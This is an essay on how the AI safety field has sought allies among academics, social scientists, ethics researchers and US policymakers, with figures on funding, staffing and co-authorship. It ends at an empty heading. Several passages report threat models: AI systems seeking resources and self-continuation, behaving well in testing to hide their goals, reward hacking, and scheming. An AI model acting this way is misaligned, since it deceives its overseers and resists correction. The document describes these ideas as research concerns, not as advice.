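# How the AI Safety Field Has Sought Allies in Other Professions

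## What AI safety is and who built it

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The name also covers the people and organisations who do it. The field began around 2000 with a few philosophers and programmers, and it grew in the 2010s with money and recruits from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Since then its members have looked for allies in older professions: university science, government, information security, law, safety engineering, insurance and medicine.

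People in and around the field disagree about which harms belong to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. By that definition, someone who checks hiring software for racial bias works in AI safety. Researchers in the field seldom use the term so broadly. Many of the definitions in *What Is AI Safety?* concern only, or mainly, catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to a whole society or worse. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use a separate name, "AI existential safety", for work against risks whose moral weight equals or exceeds that of human extinction. *AI safety fieldbuilding*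 (2026), a career guide from 80,000 Hours, uses "AI safety" for any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, including policy work. The definition matters to anyone looking for allies, because many professionals who already belong to the field under the broad definition are outsiders who need persuading under the narrow one.

### The worry and the people who first held it

In 2022, Sam Bowman, who ran an alignment research group at New York University, set out the reasoning in a guide for newcomers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Future systems could plan and reason much better than people do. Such a system, pursuing almost any simple goal to the limit, would have to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with nearly every goal. Bowman's toy example is a machine that computes more and more digits of pi and eventually needs the sun's entire energy output.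 A system could understand human values well and still have no reason to act on them. It might also behave well in testing only because it could tell that it was not yet able to reach its goal.

Bowman thought that, short of a worldwide halt to AI development, three jobs remained. Researchers must find ways to align AI systems, which means making them act on their operators' values and goals. Every group able to build such a system must then understand and use those methods. Someone must also govern the operators. Only the first job is mainly for programmers. Bowman reported a consensus in the field that the danger could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, with a more than 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe.

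Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer outside academia, had been making a version of this case for two decades. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the worry in academic terms in a 2003 paper, which popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024.

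AI safety later became a research programme that ordinary computer scientists could recognise. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task, and how a system behaves when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

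Most of the field's people came from two social movements. Yudkowsky helped start the rationalist movement, whose members try to apply reason and explicit probabilities to everyday decisions and gather on the web forum LessWrong. An early rationalist organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops that, by Bowman's account, pushed participants hard to work on AI risk. Members of the other movement, effective altruism, first concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and came to AI because they look for large problems that few others are working on. Many of them also hold to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect people far in the future. Bowman thought the link between longtermism and AI safety was shallow, because the kind of catastrophe people feared would harm huge numbers of people already alive.

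The founders of both movements were largely academics and technology workers who did not manage others. *AI safety undervalues founders* offers this as a reason the culture prizes original research above building organisations and coordinating people. If that is right, the field began with too little respect for some of the skills that other professions could have brought it.

### Bowman's map and the study of an "epistemic culture"

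Bowman wrote the guide because newcomers from mainstream AI research kept running into unfamiliar subcultures. It describes the field as it was in 2022. The people Bowman named as the core worked mostly at AI companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, at small non-profits, or at the University of California, Berkeley. They talked on the Alignment Forum, in private Slack channels and at informal events in Berkeley and Oxford, so a lawyer or safety engineer with no friends in either city would have had trouble joining in.

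Bowman described several groups close to this core. People in AI governance try to build institutions and policies, mainly within governments, that make AI more likely to turn out well. Bowman called this group "much less culturally weird" than the rest, since its members work closely with officials. Many of them thought at the time that nobody understood the problem well enough for sweeping regulation, so they focused on building expertise inside governments. The AGI optimists believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, could bring about a utopia. They played a large part in founding OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of them also worried about safety.

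The AI ethics community studies present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Bowman attributed the tension between this community and AI safety to a difference in strategy. AI ethics researchers tended to be openly left-wing and hostile to large technology companies, and a law in the United States or the European Union could greatly reduce the harms they cared about. Such a law does less to prevent a global catastrophe if a laboratory elsewhere carries on, so AI safety people avoided partisan subjects and tried to build coalitions.

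Parts of Bowman's account were out of date within months. He listed the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, among the influential names in EA. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund collapsed with it.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton University, studied the field as outsiders and published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed recalled in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022 by going through the Future Fund's grants to see who worked on AI safety. They found people trained in computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. The same few books also kept turning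 up: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

The team then looked closely at four areas where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. These were web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to an announcement of a talk by Ahmed from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the work an ethnography, a study of a group through close observation of its members.

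Ahmed and colleagues claim that the four activities reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into a single community. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, teaches students to rank problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Members share research on the forums without formal peer review, and others build on it within days. Forecasts put numbers on the danger, like the 10 per cent that Bowman reported, and make the work seem urgent. Funders offer prizes for work on questions they have chosen. According to Transformer, people who want to join the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough.

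Ahmed openly criticizes the field. In the Overthink interview, she called its ways of knowing "very limited" and less interdisciplinary than people claim. She said some computer scientists ask why it does not borrow more from systems engineering, the discipline that makes aircraft safe. The study also starts from a list of grants from an EA foundation, which biases it toward people with EA ties and leaves out anyone who worked on AI safety without such money.

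Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), writes that before 2023 many more of the people doing important AI safety work came through effective altruism than entered the field directly, and that direct entry has since become more common. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, and asked each for the four main influences on their career. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named EA conferences and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations under study, and that people may have been inclined to mention projects the funder had paid for. The common answers included more than two dozen books, blogs, groups and training programmes, but no professional association.

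### How many people, and whose money

People in AI safety have deliberately pursued field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a field grows. 80,000 Hours put the number of people working full time on the problem at "a few dozen" in 2017 and at over a thousand in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), so the two sources agree because they use largely the same count.

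Stephen McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents:

| Year | Technical research | Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

These are rough numbers. The non-technical side seems to have grown fivefold in three years, but the 2025 list includes organisations with much wider interests, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The list also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader who had worked there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and McAleese agreed to revise the entry. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Another reader thought the total was much too low, because many university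 researchers do safety work without calling it that and Chinese institutes were largely missing. McAleese accepted that the estimate really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations.

By 2026 the field seems to have outgrown the estimate of 1,100, or people now use the word "role" more loosely. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them hold full-time AI safety jobs. The estimate is therefore too low unless almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, expected about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in all other kinds of fellowship. Many of these trainees will not find work in the field, but the proportion shows that most of the effort goes into training researchers.

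McAleese places five of the technical organisations under AI security, with 21 full-time equivalents between them, but has no category for law, insurance or medicine. The categories reflect each organisation's subject, not its staff's training, so they would not show a lawyer working at a governance institute. Even so, organisations built around those professions were evidently too few to need a category.

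The field's funding is more concentrated than its workforce. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and donors with ties to EA dominate the funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, an online publication about AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, and it funds 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and MATS, the research training programme whose staff gave McAleese data. Much of what an outsider can learn about the field therefore comes from people supported by one donor. This does not make the figures wrong, but a doctor or a civil servant deciding whether to trust the field would want to know it.

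The concentration may ease. 80,000 Hours thought a stock-market listing of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, could plausibly bring a surge of donations to AI safety work, though this was far from guaranteed.

### Three routes to other professions

The AI safety field has connected with older professions in three ways. The first is training people who already worry about AI risk to work in a profession. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs, and one round drew thousands of applications. The second is hiring people who already have a profession into AI safety organisations. IAPS tried this when it sought someone to help run the fellowship, but 80,000 Hours reports that only a few qualified people applied. The third is working with a profession's own institutions, which act on AI risk without joining the AI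 safety community. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, did this through a pool of grants for safety work, which Ahmed, speaking on Overthink, put at about $20 million.

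## From 2000: university researchers

The field's first outside audience was university researchers, mainly computer scientists, most of whom ignored it for more than a decade. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the wider community worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models work internally, compared this attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

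Part of the trouble was that the arguments appeared on LessWrong, where writers made confident claims about future systems, for example that they would be rational agents or might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger wrote on the forum that such claims led some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which a beginner knows least and feels most certain. The systems also did not exist yet, so even a computer scientist who accepted the argument had no obvious experiment to run.

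### Invitations to computer scientists

The Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit concerned with existential risk, tried to change this in January 2015. It held a conference in Puerto Rico where leading AI researchers met people from the existential-risk community. Thousands of people signed an open letter from the same month, asking AI researchers to work on making systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote an accompanying list of research topics. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which it passed on to researchers as grants.

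In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors gave machine learning researchers more specific problems, which they considered "ready for experimentation today". The problems concerned accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. Besides reward hacking and unfamiliar conditions, the paper listed three problems. A system may cause side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody instructed it to avoid them. It may do work that people have too little time to check, which the field calls the problem of scalable oversight. And a system that learns by trial and error needs a way to explore without trying something disastrous.

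Amodei and colleagues told researchers that understanding these problems would help them build more useful AI, so a researcher could work on any of the five without holding a view on human extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) counts the paper among 11 highly influential works in the field, along with the research list by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that the yearly number of AI safety publications has grown since 2016. They attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the paper's appeal to researchers.

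Researchers who studied AI systems already in use also criticized the paper. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched each of three problems from the paper to a real case and looked for difficulties that the original framework did not adequately address. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by the point in the technical design process where something went wrong. This classification suits programmers, but it is less helpful when a failure starts with the people and rules around a system, where system safety engineers tend to look.

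Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, which made him hard to dismiss as fringe. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where students at a leading university could study alignment as ordinary computer science. One example of this work is a paper he wrote that year with three Berkeley colleagues, which built on inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and Andrew Ng had described in 2000, works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward the person seems to be pursuing. In the 2016 version, a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch and learn instead of acting straight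 away.

By 2020 some invitations openly mentioned existential risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) was a long survey of research directions for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. Its preface said that many of the relevant principles have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and suggested that these could lead to collaborations. It also acknowledged that the survey left out many social issues and safety problems that do not threaten humanity's existence, so ethics researchers would have found fewer of their own questions in it.

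### The call for social scientists

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, turned to a different group of academics with *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They started from a common plan for alignment. Because nobody can write down human values as a set of rules, developers would ask people many questions about which actions are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to take actions that the model scores highly.

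The plan depends on people giving good answers, and Irving and Askell doubted that they reliably would. People have biases, and different ways of asking a question bring out different ones. They may also lack the knowledge or time to answer well. For example, deciding whether an injury counts as malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system for a city takes more thought than anyone can give it in a short time.

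One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and Askell's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of these points can still follow them, and the hope is that the most convincing argument will also be the true one. Irving and Askell suspected that the method would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. A biased judge might reward whichever debater appealed to the bias, and the debate would then make the judge's errors worse.

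Only experiments can show whether ordinary people are good enough judges, and the language models of 2019 were too weak to take part in realistic ones. Irving and Askell therefore proposed studies without AI, in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. Designing such studies well requires knowing how people reason, but most AI safety researchers had a background in machine learning. Irving and Askell invited experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists to help, as well as people from neuroscience and law. OpenAI's companion post, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), announced that the company would hire social scientists to do this work full time. OpenAI researchers had also helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

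Few jobs followed. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* is an essay by a computational cognitive scientist who matched the description almost exactly, having run experiments with thousands of people and worked with computer scientists at CHAI. The author estimated that perhaps zero to two such jobs opened each year, all for people who could program and had a doctorate or similar experience. An applicant for one at DeepMind told the author that the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people. The estimate is one person's guess in what the essay calls a "hot take", though the author had spent several years looking for this kind of work.

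The essay advises most social scientists who worry about AI to switch to other work, such as technical research, policy, operations or recruiting for the field. The author had studied neuroscience for four years and cognitive science for five, and was content to leave most of that knowledge unused. The author also doubted the value of recruiting theorists from other disciplines and leaned toward mathematicians, partly because few of the best safety researchers had a background in social science. But the field had hired few social scientists, so their scarcity among its best researchers is weak evidence about what they could contribute.

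### Why the field built its own research system

In the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. Others later set up non-profits, including Apollo Research and Redwood Research. A separate system grew around these organisations, in which a young researcher can train, find a grant and publish without joining a university. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, one of its training programmes, rose about twentyfold in three years.

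Supporters of this system point first to money and computing power. In 2025, training one of the most capable models took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. The average doctoral student in computer science earned roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. According to Krueger, many researchers also believe they have to work in industry to study the best models. This belief is only partly right, because some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

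Speed is the other main argument. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that somebody who expects AGI within two years may see no point in writing papers. Peer review in computer science also works badly at present. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice.

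Companies also have drawbacks for safety research. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This strengthens the case for non-profits, where researchers have something like academic freedom and can work faster than in universities.

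None of this explains why safety researchers would avoid academic venues altogether. In 2023 Krueger wrote that when he asked researchers outside universities for their reasons, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. This is his summary of conversations, and a survey might find other reasons, but none of those he listed was that outside reviewers would have nothing to add. Submitting to a conference need not delay sharing the work either, since machine learning researchers commonly post a paper online at once and submit it as well.

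Critics say the field's isolation has led to repeated work and weaker scrutiny. Their main example of repeated work is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers trained in the safety community ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Even so, some academics have joined in, and Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe pointed in 2024 to students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

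The worry about scrutiny is clearest in research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. In a 2025 paper, researchers compared this work to the ape-language studies of about 50 years earlier, in which they thought scientists had let their hopes shape what they saw. They noted that a small, overlapping set of people, all from a community that expects AGI soon, had written most of the papers on scheming. They took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it. Outside reviewers would not remove this bias, but they would bring different expectations.

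### The split with AI ethics

The separation from AI ethics is harder to explain by speed or computing power, because ethics researchers were already studying harm from AI. Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University examined the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, and when a system fails they suspect somebody gave it the wrong objective. Ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the objective represents.

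Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers' focus on improbable future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Safety researchers who take an engineering view reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to guide changes to a model or its training.

To measure the distance between the two groups, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 mixed the two. Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together.

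In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two authors from the same side, a tendency network researchers call homophily. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent joined two safety authors, and of those that involved an ethics author, 68.2 per cent joined two ethics authors. These figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one author from each side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, about half of the links would have been between the two sides.

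The figure measures co-authorship but not who reads whom, because Roytburg and Miller did not use citations. The two camps also overlap more than the percentage suggests, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had published work that matched both keyword lists. However, the data come only from conferences, so they exclude people who publish their safety research only on LessWrong, who may be further from AI ethics than anyone in the sample.

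A small number of people connect the safety and ethics fields. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. The paper's abstract attributes most of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the results concern authors.

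This finding calls for some caution, because a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. The reliance on a few people therefore reflects how academics collaborate much more than it reflects this quarrel. Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide. It found that 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

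Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the way people talk about AI safety helps keep the groups apart. On 1 November 2023, they searched two academic databases for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and they followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system fail even if it is not resisting human control. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers on existential risk.

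Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh therefore argue that describing AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe shuts out researchers and practitioners who are committed to safety for other reasons. They say it may also mislead the public about what the field does, and that people who reject the predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures. They would rather present AI safety as the latest branch of technological safety, alongside the safety of aircraft and medicines, but they add that existential risk still deserves research and debate.

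Their review shows that plenty of technical work on safer AI has no existential motive. It is less certain how much of this work belongs to one field. A search for "robust" will turn up many papers on noisy data whose authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, and the review excludes the forums where the existential-risk community holds much of its discussion. It also includes no survey of whether the existential framing had put people off. Saphra's comparison with religious recruitment suggests that it does put some people off, but a literature review cannot show how many.

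### Sharing problems and studying people

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, proposes a way for the sides to work together. It describes four ways of handling the tension. Some people try to discredit the other side, and some refuse to discuss the disagreement. Others share conferences and panels but talk past each other, which keeps the peace but leaves problems that need both groups unsolved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth approach, which they call critical bridging, in which people state openly where they disagree and cooperate where they can. They recommend starting with problems both groups already study, and leave aside the harder tasks of merging the communities or reconciling their moral and political views.

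To find such problems, they compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference covers only AI safety, so they took the safety papers from their earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy.

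The concerns of ethics and safety researchers overlapped considerably. Both groups worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their decisions. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people whom a system has treated badly can contest its decisions, while safety researchers want them in order to catch faults before they do harm. Both distrust many of the benchmarks that developers use to measure AI systems. Both also study what happens when the world changes after a system is trained, with ethics researchers asking whether it stays fair and safety researchers asking whether it still works.

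Some methods hardly spread from one field to the other. Ethics researchers often include the people affected by a system in designing it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in AI safety. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which the ethics papers did not examine. Each field could plausibly learn from the other.

The two collections have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the language of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of this convergence by making all scientific prose sound the same. They also accept that identifying common problems achieves little if researchers remain in separate institutions, and that compromise could weaken demands that ought to stay firm. Roytburg and Miller had already found that the divide persisted despite shared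 themes, and concluded that the barriers were more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, researchers will need funding and joint posts as well as a list of common problems.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) looked at those practical barriers for research that collects data directly from people, the kind Irving and Askell had asked for seven years earlier. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two communities together.

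Researchers from every background wanted to do more of this work. In the survey, they rated how much various barriers had affected them on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time had the highest average, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. After losing a major grant, one interviewee gave up a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve research on people, so some of those best placed to work quickly cannot easily do such research.

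Researchers' attitudes were also an obstacle. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least, and they saw less advantage in human methods than researchers who study AI in its social setting did. Bo and colleagues still estimated that technical researchers modestly preferred human methods when a harm was serious and current. Several junior researchers described supervisors who discouraged studies using these methods. One doctoral student planned to hide such work in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. A theorist feared that colleagues would dismiss her studies of people as women's work.

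The sample probably makes the field look friendlier to this research than it is, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. People who attend a conference on bridging the two communities and then volunteer for an interview about human research are unlikely to be its strongest opponents. The researchers also warn against "human-washing", or adding a few human participants to make a weak study look rigorous.

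### The Alignment Project

The UK government made the largest recent appeal to academics. On 30 July 2025 its AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, described in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT published comments at the launch from Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, who called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time.

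AISI told applicants that no single discipline could solve the problem, and named fields including the cognitive sciences, learning theory (the mathematics of what a machine can learn from data) and information theory (the mathematics of storing and sending messages). The research agenda also included game theory, which economists use to study how people act when the outcome depends on others' choices. The advisory board included the psychologist Marcelo Mattar of New York University and computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

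The offer addressed several complaints that had driven researchers out of universities. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government also promised up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits for experiments universities could not normally afford. Grant holders could consult AISI's alignment researchers, which helps a mathematician or psychologist new to the subject.

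AISI says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. In February 2026 it awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, roughly one for every 13 applications. The response suggests that by 2025 a shortage of funding held academics back more than a lack of interest did. By the time of the awards, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project. Some of the money therefore comes from companies that sell advanced AI, and the fund's other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

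One grant went to three investigators at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, a centre for machine learning research. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that the money would pay five researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. This is a central safety question, but the people studying it were already AI researchers. Bo and colleagues name the Alignment Project among several funds whose technical framing, in their view, discourages researchers from writing proposals for research on people. They do not show that this happened, and AISI's call mentioned cognitive science. Counting the funded projects by discipline would be a better test than examining the wording of the call.

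The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 when it announced the grants. AISI later closed applications and wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

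## From 2018: government and policy staff

AI researchers can tell a legislature what a system might do, but few know how to turn a warning into law. From about 2018, people in AI governance tried to bring more technical knowledge into governments. Their largest effort was in Washington, where donors funded a research centre and later the salaries of staff in public offices. This effort gave the field a presence in government but also made it powerful enemies.

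### What policy staff know

A bill in the US Congress usually goes first to a committee with authority over its subject. The committee amends the text in a session called a markup and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. Irwin (2026) explains in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* that committee staff supply most of the technical knowledge in briefings, which each member's own staff then adapt to the member's priorities. Some committees cannot advance bills. The House select committee on China, for example, has a team of technology staff but cannot hold markups, so a scientist who convinced all its members would still need another committee to advance a bill.

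Experienced staff also know that a small bill can pass as part of a larger one. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

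Each agency has its own powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls the export of advanced chips, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and has no power over chip sales. Reading an agency's budget takes a different kind of expertise. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to the NSF about its request for $66 million for AI work and the equivalent of 90 more full-time staff. He had noticed that the request did not disclose how many of those staff would work on AI. He could press for an answer because Senate rules give his committee jurisdiction over the agency. Procurement matters too, because a government can set conditions for the AI it buys without passing a law.

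Few people in Washington know both AI and government. In October 2026 Irwin found that no House member appeared to have a staffer working only on AI, though Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Fewer than 1 per cent of people who earn doctorates in AI enter government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation for donors. Government hiring is slow, and companies pay far more.

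Congress once employed its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s during a push for smaller government. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how companies and other outside groups have supplied expertise in its place. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

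### From Georgetown to the Horizon Institute

The field's main early investment in policy expertise was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

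Some of CSET's staff soon moved into government. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. There he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain non-profits. Borrowed staff usually stay on their home institution's payroll. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Under other agreements the outside organisation bears the cost, and most of the later problems came from those agreements.

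In 2022 Open Philanthropy began to place people directly, supporting 15 people in the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity, which is protection against dangerous diseases and biological weapons. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Only three of the AI fellows worked inside government, one at the federal cybersecurity agency, one in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and one with a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

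Most of these fellows already had a profession. They included a physician, an international lawyer who specialised in arms control, and an astrophysicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. One had been a lobbyist for the American Psychological Association, and another had helped start-ups sell technology to federal agencies. Three of the 15 biographies mention earlier work at institutes concerned with existential or long-term risk. The biographies don't show what the fellows believed, but the class seems to have mixed people from the AI safety field with professionals from elsewhere.

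### How the Horizon Fellowship works

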